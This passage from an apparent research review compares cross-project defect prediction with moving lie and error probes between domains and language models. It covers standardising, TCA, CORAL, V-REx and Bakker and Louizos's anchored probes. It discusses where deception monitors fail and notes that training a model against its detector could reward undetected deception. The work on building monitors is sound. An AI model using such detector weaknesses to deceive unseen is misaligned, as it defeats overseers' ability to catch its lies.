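|---|---|---|---|
| Source project only | 0.210 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| 20% of the target's bugs | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.138 |
| Source project plus 20% of the target's bugs | 0.298 | 0.214 | 0.156 |
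| 80% of the target's bugs | 0.344 | 0.219 | 0.192 |

With no labels from the target, only BLAZE was of much use. It kept 78% of the score it got with a fifth of the target's bugs. One plausible reason is its pretrained representation of code. Another is that BLAZE ranks files with the same language model that selected the 300 candidates. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The language model may also have seen some of these well-known projects during training.

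Adding the source project to a small set of target labels helped all three models on average, but it lowered the score by more than 0.01 in 30% of the pairs for BLAZE and COOBA, and in 10% for TRANP-CNN. BLAZE's average gain was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for several pairs sharing a target.

The same pair could help one model and hurt another. When the source was the web publishing system Wagtail and the target was Docker Compose, a tool for running software in containers, the extra data raised BLAZE's score by 0.016 and lowered COOBA's by 0.240. Any two models agreed in only 44% to 54% of cases on whether a pair helped, hurt or made no real difference. Since each result comes from a single training run, some of the smaller disagreements are probably noise.

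The number of labelled bugs in a project was the best predictor of its gain. Projects with fewer labels tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.65 for TRANP-CNN and −0.56 for BLAZE. Similarity between projects was a poor predictor. Rao and Chimalakonda measured the distance between two projects by how accurately a linear classifier could tell their files apart, and found no relation to the gain. But this accuracy was at least 97.6% for every pair, so it varied too little to predict much. BLAZE did gain more when both projects belonged to the same field, although every such pair came from data science.

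Choosing the source project carefully made little difference. With a randomly chosen source, models scored 78% to 90% as high as with the best available one, depending on the model. Projects on which TRANP-CNN and COOBA did well locally tended to be worse sources for other projects.

### How far the comparison with AI detectors holds

Defect predictors and probes are usually small classifiers, and both learn from unreliable labels. Classes in the Jureczko data were labelled using an automatic text search through the record of code changes, so a bug that nobody had found yet, or that a developer described in an unexpected way, leaves its class labelled as clean. Labels for lies are unreliable for different reasons, such as uncertainty about what the model believes, but the effect on training is similar.

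Defect predictors and activation probes differ more in their features. People designed the code metrics, so a number such as lines of code means the same thing in every project. Longer code tends to have more bugs nearly everywhere, which may be why predictors trained on other projects rarely rank clean code as buggier than defective code. In the corrected benchmark, the best version of every method averaged an AUROC of at least 0.49 on every collection. Individual releases could score lower, but none of those averages was close to the 0.109 of the probe that ranked false denials in reverse. A direction in activation space has no agreed meaning, and the feature it picks up can correlate with lying in one domain and honesty in another.

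Code metrics also contain less information about the label than model activations do. Herbold and colleagues mention an old suspicion that predictors based on these metrics have reached a performance ceiling, and the weak within-project results fit this. Probes start with a much higher AUROC. On AEEEM, going from within-project prediction to unadjusted pooling lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.72, while moving a deception probe in the 70B Llama model to another dataset lowered AUROC from 0.983 to 0.732 on average. The low success rates in software are therefore a poor guide to how well probes will transfer, since many of those failures would have happened without any transfer.

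This difference gives some reason for optimism about probes. A defect predictor may fail because the metrics don't contain the information it needs. When a probe fails, the activations often do contain that information, since another probe trained on the target domain succeeds on the same activations. Activations are also learned, like the representation BLAZE uses, and may include a general signal that nobody would have thought to define as a metric, but they also give a probe far more opportunities to rely on shortcuts than metrics do.

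The software results justify comparing probes with two kinds of baseline. The first uses no activations, only simple measures such as response length and word counts. These are the counterparts of module size, and they explained a good part of some probes' scores, as described in earlier sections. The second is training on all available data, pooled without adjustment, because many published remedies did worse than that.

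Researchers should also compare a borrowed probe with one trained on a few target examples. Most of the studies described so far compare it with one trained on a full target dataset. That comparison shows how much performance is lost in transfer, but a developer with 30 labelled transcripts from a new domain needs to know whether using data from other domains would produce a better probe than using those 30 alone. The results from bug localisation suggest that it often would but would sometimes produce a worse one, so the developer should keep some of the 30 for testing.

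A test on one pair of domains in one direction is weak evidence about other pairs or directions. The Firefox predictor would have looked like a success if nobody had tested the reverse direction, and Rao and Chimalakonda would have reached a different conclusion from each of their three models alone. The apparent distance between two domains is also an unreliable guide to transfer, because a gap between two clusters of activations need not affect a detector's ranking.

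Test data also need to be checked for overlap with the training data. A defect predictor can score well by memorizing files that persist between versions, and a probe could do so by memorizing features of a scenario, question or system prompt if transcripts that share it appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by scenario rather than at random prevents this.

Defect prediction offers no guidance on what happens when a model is trained against its detector, because code doesn't change in response to a predictor. Developers may test the flagged parts more thoroughly, which alters later labels, but flagging one buggy function doesn't make the next one harder to detect. A language model's deception might become harder to detect if its developers used a detector's scores in training, since the training could reward deception that the detector misses. Testing on later data,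 as Bangash and colleagues did, would reveal ordinary drift between versions of a model, but to find out whether a detector still works after such training, researchers would have to train a model against it and then retest the detector on lies that they can identify by other means.

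## Making source and target data look alike

Developers can use unlabeled metrics or activations from a new project or domain to adjust a detector trained on another. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Most methods try to make the source and target data look alike, in the hope that a rule learned on the source will also work on the target.

### Rescaling the features

Suppose a predictor flags every file longer than 350 lines. Files in the source project have a mean length of 200 lines and a standard deviation of 100, while files in the target project have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400. If lengths follow a bell curve in both projects, the predictor flags about 7% of source files and 95% of target files.

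Standardising replaces each length $x$ with its distance from its own project's mean $m$, in units of that project's standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

A source file of 350 lines and a target file of 1,600 lines both have $z = 1.5$. The standardised rule therefore flags the roughly 7% of target files that are longer than 1,600 lines.

This calculation uses no information about bugs. The longest files in the target might come from a reliable code generator and be the safest in the project. The raw rule would wrongly treat them as risky, and so would the standardised rule. With a single metric, standardising moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the files, so the AUROC stays the same.

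When a predictor uses several metrics, rescaling them can change how it ranks files. If it adds up file length and the number of recent changes, and lengths vary four times as much in the target as in the source, length dominates the sum. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation in the target restores the relative influence that the predictor learned to give each one.

Early methods in defect prediction were simpler. Watanabe and colleagues (2008) multiplied each target metric by the source's mean and divided it by the target's mean. Herbold reports that in transfers between versions of two projects, average recall rose from 0.50 to 0.65 and precision fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

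The benchmark's leading method, which takes logarithms and aligns medians, doesn't adjust the spread either. Cruz and Ochimizu (2009), in *Towards logistic regression models for predicting fault-prone code across software projects*, introduced the logarithms to make metrics more comparable between projects. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Project Defect Prediction With Meta-Learning* (2018) gives the adjustment for a target metric, which in logarithms is

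$$x' = \log(1 + x) + \mathrm{median}_S - \mathrm{median}_T$$

where both medians are of the logarithms. (Herbold's survey prints the two medians the other way round, which would double the gap instead of closing it.) On a logarithmic scale, a shift is a ratio. If the medians in the example equal the means, the threshold of 350 lines is 1.75 times the source's median, so it becomes about 1,750 lines in the target.

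The original evidence for this method was slim. Cruz and Ochimizu trained a logistic regression on three design metrics from one Java product and tested it on two others. The adjusted model's probabilities fitted the data slightly better on one target and by a larger margin on the other. The logarithms helped when the target's data were less spread out than the source's.

### Training only on similar cases

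*On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, 2009) changed which cases the predictor learns from. The idea came from an informal trial in which a predictor trained on NASA's records found bugs for a Turkish software company that had no records of its own.

The researchers used seven NASA projects, each from a different site and team, and the 19 code metrics shared by all seven. For every module in the target's test set, they found the ten modules in the other six projects with the most similar metrics, measured by Euclidean distance. They merged these neighbours, removed duplicates and trained a naive Bayes classifier on 90% of what was left. The selection uses no bug labels from the source or target projects.

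The table shows the median percentage of buggy modules that each predictor detected, followed by the percentage of clean modules that it flagged.

| Target project | All borrowed data | Nearest neighbours only | Target's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 | 98 / 91 | 82 / 44 | 80 / 33 |
| KC1 | 94 / 60 | 65 / 24 | 82 / 35 |
| KC2 | 94 / 67 | 79 / 25 | 82 / 26 |
| KC3 | 81 / 27 | 65 / 18 | 80 / 21 |
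| MC2 | 83 / 71 | 56 / 31 | 67 / 36 |
| MW1 | 90 / 68 | 68 / 33 | 50 / 26 |
| PC1 | 99 / 94 | 77 / 48 | 62 / 28 |

The filter reduced false alarms on every project, and more than halved them on five, but it also missed more bugs. It did not beat the target's own data on both measures for any of the seven. The results were somewhat better when the researchers used the NASA data to predict bugs in the Turkish company's controllers for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a refrigerator. False alarms fell from 50–62% to 25–38%. Detection stayed the same for two controllers and fell from 100% to 70% for the third.

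Raising the threshold would also have lowered both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. On PC1, the unfiltered predictor flags almost everything, so part of the improvement may come from flagging less. Turhan and colleagues measured these two rates and a combination of them, which don't show whether the filter improved the ranking.

The researchers recommend the filter only as a stopgap. On five of the seven projects, a predictor trained on 100 of the project's own modules did as well as one trained on more, and the other two projects needed 200 or 300. They estimate that a team can build and test 100 modules in two to four person-months. The training modules were random samples from finished projects, so the first 100 modules of a new project might be less informative.

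The same filter could select training transcripts for a probe by comparing activations. But Azizian and colleagues found that activations cluster by task, so the nearest transcripts would mostly be those with a similar subject or format. That helps if similar-looking tasks share a rule. The filter also returns ten neighbours for every target case, even when nothing in the source data resembles it.

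### Transfer component analysis

Nam, Pan and Kim (2013), in *Transfer Defect Learning*, used transfer component analysis (TCA), which builds new features on which the two projects look alike. Each new feature is a weighted combination of the old ones. In its linear form, TCA chooses the weights $W$ by solving

$$\min_W \; \lVert W^\top \bar{x}_S - W^\top \bar{x}_T \rVert^2 + \rho\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top C\, W = I$$

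Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_T$ are the average source and target cases, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the combined data. The first term is the gap between the two averages after the transformation. The second term discourages large weights, and $\rho$ sets how strongly. The constraint gives every new feature a variance of 1. Without it, the best solution would set all the weights to zero, which makes any two projects identical. A nonlinear version can match more than the averages.

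If file length differs greatly between the projects and the share of comment lines does not, TCA gives length little weight and relies on the share of comment lines. This works well only if that share predicts bugs, and TCA can't take this into account because it doesn't use labels. The classifier trained on the new features does use labels, but it can't recover what TCA has discarded.

The result depends heavily on how the metrics are scaled beforehand. For example, if each project is standardised by its own mean, both averages are zero and the linear version has no difference to reduce. Nam and colleagues therefore added rules for choosing the scaling, and called the combination TCA+. The rules compare the two projects using summary statistics of the distances between all pairs of files within each project.

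| Scaling | When TCA+ uses it |
|---|---|
| None | The distances have about the same mean and standard deviation in both projects |
| Every metric to a range from 0 to 1 | The number of files and the smallest and largest distances all differ greatly |
| Both projects by the mean and spread of only one | The standard deviation of the distances differs greatly (the number of files helps decide which project to use) |
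| Each project by its own mean and spread | In all other cases |

The researchers tested 26 pairs of projects from two collections, using logistic regression. On the ReLink collection, the average F-measure rose from 0.49 without adaptation to 0.61 with TCA+, compared with 0.53 for within-project prediction. On AEEEM, it rose from 0.32 to 0.41, about the same as the within-project score of 0.42. But the F-measure depends on the threshold, and predictors trained on other projects may have ranked ReLink's files quite well even without adaptation, since Herbold and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 there by pooling data without adjustment.

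### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Leaving out the terms for limited sample size, it is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the share of target cases that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. The other terms are:

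- $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source cases that $h$ gets wrong. Ordinary training reduces it.
- $d(S,T)$ is a distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the same type, such as two linear probes, and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce. It doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it.
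- $\lambda$ is the smallest possible sum of source error and target error for a single classifier of that type. It is small only if one rule works in both domains.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

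In the file-length example, suppose the predictor is perfect on the source and the target has the opposite label at every standardised length. The source error is zero, and the distance is also zero because standardising makes the two distributions match. But any classifier that is wrong on a share $e$ of the source is wrong on $1-e$ of the target, so its two errors add up to 1 and $\lambda$ equals 1. The predictor is wrong on every target file, which the bound allows.

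Once the distributions match, further alignment has no difference left to remove and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. Rescaling the data to make them match can change $\lambda$, because it changes the classifiers' inputs. If the bugs are in files above 350 lines in one project and above 1,600 in the other, no single threshold on raw length fits both projects, but a threshold of $z = 1.5$ on standardised length does. Standardising helps in that case but fails when the labels are reversed. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those data can distinguish between them.

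In lecture slides, Tian (2024) gives a related bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the source's and the target's labelling rules. This version makes the role of the labels clearer, but neither bound can be calculated without target labels.

For probes, the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical limit on error. If some linear probe can separate the two domains perfectly, half the distance is 1, and the bound only guarantees that the error is at most 100%. This is probably the usual case when activations cluster by task.

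A reversed ranking doesn't by itself prove that $\lambda$ is large. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies partly reversed the ranking of ordinary statements, even though a probe trained on both kinds of data worked on both. Alignment might not have found the rule this joint probe learned, because it could just as easily match the source's lies to the target's honest statements as to the target's lies. Jayabahu fixed a reversed truth probe by training on new cases with labels, which alignment doesn't have.

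### Centring activations

The simplest form of alignment for a probe is to subtract each domain's average activation. If $\mu_T$ is the average in the target, the score becomes

$$w^\top (h - \mu_T) + b = w^\top h + (b - w^\top \mu_T)$$

The last bracket is the same for every target case, so centring can correct a threshold, but it can't raise a low AUROC within one domain or fix the reversed rankings of the deception probes described earlier.

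Centring can do more during training if the training data come from several tasks. The RAGTruth detectors, for instance, could do well by recognising business descriptions, the task with the most hallucinations. Subtracting each task's own average before fitting the probe removes most of this shortcut. The techniques that erased truth directions in an earlier section could remove more of it by erasing the directions that identify the task, but they would also erase any information in those directions about right and wrong answers within a task. Removing a shortcut also does not strengthen the remaining signal, which was weak in RAGTruth.

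Centring can also do harm when lies are rarer in the target than in the source. Suppose a probe's scores average −1 for honest responses and +1 for lies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. In a balanced source, the overall average is 0, and a threshold of 0 flags about 2% of honest responses. If the target has the same score distributions but only one lie per thousand responses, its overall average is −0.998. Centring then adds 0.998 to every score, which moves the average for honest responses to almost 0, so the probe flags about half of them instead of 2%.

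Standardising and covariance matching carry the same risk, since the share of lies affects a domain's spread as well as its average.

In their deception experiments, Yoo and Skapars standardised the source and target activations with the source's mean and spread. This is one of the options in TCA+, and it avoids the false alarms in the example, but it keeps any difference in spread between the domains. Using each target's own mean would not have changed their AUROCs, but using its own spread might have.

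### Matching covariances

*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* tested a stronger form of alignment on probes that predict, before Gemma-3-4B writes an answer, whether it will be wrong. The study used nine medical datasets and five in which the answer appears in a supplied passage. Within each group, the researchers trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one. They mostly used 250 of the activation's 2,560 numbers.

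The method, CORAL (short for correlation alignment), multiplies the standardised source activations by

$$A = C_S^{-1/2}\, C_T^{1/2}$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of source and target. Multiplying by $C_S^{-1/2}$ removes the source's own pattern of variances and correlations, and multiplying by $C_T^{1/2}$ imposes the target's. The researchers then refitted the probe on the transformed source data. They estimated $C_T$ from 97 to 99 unlabelled target prompts that they kept out of the test. Unlike centring, this can change the probe's direction and therefore its ranking.

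The table gives average AUROCs. "Strongest" means the 250 numbers that best separated right from wrong answers in the pooled source data, and "most stable" means those whose separation was strong relative to how much it varied between source datasets.

| Transfer | Numbers used | Without CORAL | With CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a new medical dataset | Strongest 250 | 0.657 | 0.691 |
| To a new medical dataset | Most stable 250 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
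| To a new passage dataset | Strongest 250 | 0.807 | 0.793 |
| To a new passage dataset | Most stable 250 | 0.780 | 0.768 |
| Medical to passage | All 2,560 | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| Passage to medical | All 2,560 | 0.489 | 0.476 |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant, and nearly all of it comes from MedRedQA, a collection of questions from a patient forum. The AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.539 to 0.819, but its test set contains only eight wrong answers. Across the other eight medical datasets, the average gain was 0.004. On AfriMed-QA, CORAL lowered the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.762. Choosing the most stable numbers, which requires no target data, produced almost as large a gain as CORAL did in the first row.

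CORAL had too little data, which may explain part of this. A covariance matrix for 250 numbers has 31,375 distinct entries, and 97 prompts are too few to estimate them reliably. A larger unlabelled sample would be easy to collect and might give better results. It seems less likely to help transfer between medical and passage questions, where the probes performed at chance before alignment and there was little signal to preserve.

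The study also tested whether probes lose more AUROC when transferred between more distant domains. It measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel version of the gap that TCA minimises. Over the nine medical datasets, the correlation between distance and AUROC loss was 0.25, which is far from significant. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result gives no reason to expect that shrinking this distance will make a probe transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly finds that better alignment doesn't mean better transfer when probes are moved from one language model to another.

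### Penalising uneven performance

When the training data come from several domains, one can also try to prevent a probe from relying on features that work in only some of them. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) does this by adding a penalty when the probe's loss differs between domains:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M} L_e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_e(L_e)$$

$L_e$ is the average cross-entropy on source domain $e$, $M$ is the number of source domains, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two domains, the average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04, so a penalty with $\beta = 10$ adds 0.4, for a total of 0.8. A probe with a loss of 0.45 in both domains has a higher average but no penalty, so its total is 0.45. The method needs labels from several source domains and nothing from the target, so strictly speaking it isn't alignment.

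V-REx probes for errors in Gemma outperformed ordinary logistic regression on the same 2,560 numbers, but the gain came from a change in the training procedure, not from the V-REx penalty. The average AUROC was 0.669 compared with 0.627 on a new medical dataset, and 0.790 compared with 0.763 on a new passage dataset. The researchers had also switched to a different optimiser that stopped early. When they kept that procedure but removed the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, the probes scored 0.691 and 0.795, so the penalty may have slightly reduced the gain.

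In a similar control, probes that used 250 numbers picked at random averaged 0.678 on medical questions and 0.788 on passage questions, well above the scores with all 2,560. Much of the benefit of choosing features carefully therefore came from giving the probe fewer numbers to overfit.

The researchers also checked whether each chosen number shifted in the same direction for wrong answers in every source dataset. Only 10.7% of the "most stable" numbers for medical questions did. The rest were higher for wrong answers in some datasets and lower in others. Choosing numbers partly for a consistent direction raised the consistent share to 58%, but the AUROC on new medical datasets was 0.677, no better than with randomly chosen numbers.

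## Detectors whose source and target have different features

The alignment methods in the previous section only work when the source and target share the same measurements, which they often don't. One software project may record 20 metrics and another 61. Two language models may produce activations of different lengths whose entries don't correspond. Before a detector trained on one can be used on the other, someone has to work out which features match.

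### Matching metrics by their values

The NASA datasets that Nam and Kim used in 2015 have 37 metrics and those in the AEEEM collection have 61, but the only metric they share is lines of code. Their method, heterogeneous defect prediction, pairs metrics whose values are distributed alike, whatever the metrics are called:

1. Rank the source's metrics by how informative they are about its bugs, and keep the top 15%.
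2. Score every pair of one source metric and one target metric by how similar their values are. The main version uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution.
3. Drop every pair with a score of 0.05 or less.
4. Choose the pairs with the highest total score, using no metric twice.
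5. Train a logistic regression on the matched source metrics and apply it to the matched target metrics.

Suppose source metrics A and B score 0.8 and 0.4 with target metric C, and 0.3 and 0.5 with target metric D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.3, while the other arrangement gives 0.7, so the method chooses the first. With a cutoff of 0.9, no pair would be left and the method would make no prediction.

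None of these steps uses the target's labels, so two metrics can have identical distributions but relate to bugs in opposite ways. For example, a source project might have five files that call 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 methods, where the two files with the most calls are buggy. The target project counts lines of comments instead and has the same five values, but its two least-commented files are buggy. A predictor that flags values above 35 is right about every source file, but in the target it flags two clean files and misses both buggy ones, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

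One of the real matches paired the number of methods a class can call with the number of distinct operands in a function. Both numbers rise with complexity, and the predictor had an AUROC of 0.946. Another match paired lines of code in a project called Safe with lines of code in Velocity and scored 0.391, because buggy classes in Velocity tend to be shorter than clean ones. So even the same metric can relate to bugs differently in two projects. Nam and Kim wanted to filter out such matches but could not see how to without target labels.

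### How often metric matching worked

Of 600 possible pairings between 28 datasets, 378 (63%) had no metrics left after the cutoff, though every target still had at least one usable source. The method equalled or beat a predictor trained on half of the target's own data in 67.6% of the other 222 pairings. Its median AUROC was 0.724, compared with 0.657 for predictors trained on the target's own data and 0.636 for predictors that used only the metrics recorded in both source and target.

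The p-value makes small projects much easier to match than large ones. A gap of 0.2 between two distributions gives a p-value of about 0.27 with 50 values on each side, and less than one in a million with 500. The seven smallest targets, with 36 to 121 modules each, account for 107 of the 222 predictions. On those seven, the method did at least as well as within-project prediction 86% of the time, compared with 50% on the other 21. The within-project predictors for the smallest targets were also weak baselines. The one for the project ar5 learned from 18 modules, about four of them buggy.

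Raising the cutoff to 0.90 increased the median AUROC to 0.852, and every remaining prediction beat the within-project one. But only 21% of the targets still had a prediction, and those targets were probably mostly small.

In 2017, Nam, Kim and three colleagues repeated the comparison on 34 datasets and 962 pairings. This time they also selected the most informative metrics for the within-project predictors, which reached a median AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.711 for metric matching. On EQ, one of the AEEEM projects, the within-project score rose from 0.583 in 2015 to 0.801 in 2017, while metric matching hardly changed (0.783 and 0.776). Much of the advantage reported for metric matching in 2015 therefore seems to have come from comparing it with within-project predictors that lacked metric selection.

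The 2017 study added a baseline from Nam and Kim that needs no bug labels and flags code with many above-median metrics. It scored 0.702, only 0.009 below metric matching. The small difference makes sense because a matched predictor mainly learns from another project that higher metric values mean more bugs, which the unsupervised method already assumes. On Velocity, where this assumption is wrong, both methods scored below 0.5.

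Chen, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested the point more broadly in *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*, comparing five heterogeneous methods with five unsupervised ones on 34 projects. The heterogeneous methods were not significantly better than some of the unsupervised ones, especially Zhou and colleagues' simple methods based on module size. This held for AUROC, the F-measure and four measures that account for how much code developers must inspect. The two kinds of method found partly different bugs, so a team might gain from using both.

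### Why a probe can't be copied to another model

Activations in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 numbers and those in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, so a probe for one can't read the other. (Transcoder features have the same problem, since each transcoder learns its own list.)

A probe can fail on a new model even when both models' activation vectors have the same length. Suppose someone rotated all the vectors in a model's residual stream and adjusted every weight that reads or writes them to compensate. The model would produce the same text, but a probe trained before the rotation would fail because its direction would no longer match the feature it was trained to detect. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share an orientation. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across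 Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that trivia probes copied from one to the other had an average AUROC of 0.480, where chance is 0.5.

Their solution builds on relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both models read the same set of examples, called anchors. Each new activation is then described by its angles to the anchors' activations instead of by its own numbers:

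$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors and $h$ is the activation in the monitored model. For every model, the list has $k$ numbers, one per anchor, in the same order.

Suppose two anchors have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in one model, and a new example has $(0.87, 0.5)$. Its angles to the anchors are 30° and 60°. In a second model, rotated by a quarter turn, the anchors are at $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the example is at $(-0.5, 0.87)$. The angles are still 30° and 60°, although the example's first coordinate has changed from 0.87 to −0.5. Real models are not rotated copies of one another, so the method works only to the extent that they arrange the same examples at similar angles.

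Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 131,072 numbers, which they reduce to 300 or 600 angles. They train a logistic regression on the angles from one model, freeze it and apply it to a second model. They have to run the anchors through the second model once, without labels.

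For metric matching, Nam and Kim had to guess which metrics correspond by comparing their distributions, whereas the anchors' identities are known. Bakker and Louizos also tried hiding the identities of 600 anchors and matching them using only the distances between anchors within each model. This recovered 20.7% of the identities overall, but only 5% to 10% between model families. Probes using the guessed matches had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 when the identities were known and 0.548 when the matches were random.

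### Moving probes between models

The experiments cover three kinds of task. The trivia probes predict which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The guard probes predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, would call a response unsafe. The MATH probes read the first 128 tokens of a solution and predict whether its final answer will be correct. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the target models. For the last column, the researchers chose the source probe that transferred best among the other models, a method that requires no labels from the target.

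| Test set | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia, two options) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails (guard) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (guard) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Describing activations by angles loses little information and even helps on MATH. The transferred MATH probe does as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model.

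The trivia results are weaker evidence than they seem that a probe can detect a model's errors, because the correct option is the same for every model and a probe can succeed without detecting anything about the individual model. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict the option a model was about to choose, and these transferred almost perfectly. But the models answered 96% of the two-option SciQ questions correctly, so such a probe could do very well there by identifying the correct option.

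MATH is a better test because each model gets different problems wrong. But the same problems still tend to be hard for different models, so a probe that measured difficulty would transfer well. A classifier given only the problem text would show how much of the 0.780 comes from difficulty.

Some probes failed completely when transferred to another model. On TruthfulQA, probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. That model was also the least accurate of the six on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly. Across all the trivia datasets, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89. The same pattern appeared between sizes of Llama. A probe from the 1B model scored 0.948 on the 70B model, almost as high as the 70B model's own probe, but a probe from the 70B model scored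 0.505 on the 1B model. Developers can therefore label data on a small model and use the resulting probe to monitor a larger one.

Accuracy doesn't explain every failure. MATH probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, where a probe trained on the model itself reached 0.787. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may be because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, but they can't separate that effect from those of other differences in design and training.

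The guard probes were less reliable. A probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829 on BeaverTails, and one moved the other way scored 0.429. At a false positive rate of 10%, a model's own anchored probe caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails responses, while a transferred one caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the rates were 66% and 53%. With Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B as targets, AUROCs on BeaverTails were 0.630 and 0.575, but these models rarely gave unsafe responses, and a test set for GPT-OSS contained about three of them.

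Geometry alone could not have identified the bad transfers in advance. Bakker and Louizos measured how well two models agreed on the distances between anchors, and this agreement had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27 with transfer, depending on how they measured transfer.

Updating the same model is a much smaller change. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes for unsafe prompts lost between 0.05 and 0.10 AUROC. Anchored probes lost at most 0.012 in the 7B model and about 0.03 to 0.04 in the 3B model. Developers update models often, so this may be the most useful result.

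None of these tasks involves deception. The *Rift* probes for lies did transfer between model families, but possibly by detecting the fiction-game prompt.

### Changing the model and the data together

Developers who adopt a new model often use it for new tasks too. Bakker and Louizos therefore tested their probes on related datasets, keeping the anchors from the source dataset.

| Source → target | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
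|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA → SciQ | 0.749 | 0.880 | 0.826 |
| SciQ → TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.743 |
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

The most encouraging result is in the first row, where the model is fixed and the anchored probe scores 0.753 on GSM8K, compared with 0.630 for the ordinary probe. An anchored probe transferred from a different model still does better than an ordinary probe used on the model it was trained on.

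It isn't clear why anchoring helps when the model stays the same. One plausible explanation is that 300 angles give a probe fewer ways to overfit than several thousand raw numbers, as with the 250 random numbers in the previous section. If so, part of the gain doesn't come from the anchors, and a smaller ordinary probe might get it too. Using all the layers is probably not the reason, because on MATH an anchored probe that read a single layer scored 0.816, compared with 0.818 for all of them.

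Anchoring did not improve the guard probes on average. Anchored probes had an average AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.783 for ordinary ones. Transfer was harder from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, to the real conversations in Toxic-chat than in the other direction. Toxic-chat conversations lie slightly farther from the nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails examples do from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor, so the BeaverTails anchors may describe them poorly. But drawing half the anchors from each dataset did not raise the average AUROC, and after source selection the average fell from 0.750 to 0.704 (in a variant that averages each anchor over a whole response).

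### Learned adapters

Anchors provide a fixed translation between models, but the translation can also be trained. Guy Bar-Shalom and colleagues did this in 2025 with ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that Bakker and Louizos describe as the closest earlier system to theirs. ACT-ViT passes a model's activations across layers and tokens through a linear adapter specific to that model. A vision transformer, a network originally designed for images, then classifies the adapted activations. All the models share this transformer, which is trained on labelled activations from many combinations of model and dataset.

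An adapter might learn to correct for an unusual model such as GPT-OSS, where fixed anchors failed on MATH. But every new model needs training data for its adapter. For a hallucination detector, somebody would normally have to check answers to produce that data, and anchors avoid this labelling work.

### What a mapping leaves unsolved

The guard results allow a rough comparison of the losses from changing the training data and changing the model. An anchored probe trained on Toxic-chat in the target model scores 0.875 on Toxic-chat. Training it on BeaverTails instead lowers the score to 0.702, and taking it from another model lowers it further, to 0.651. When BeaverTails is the test set, the corresponding scores are 0.949, 0.855 and 0.796. In both cases, changing the data lowers the score more than changing the model does, even though both datasets concern unsafe responses.

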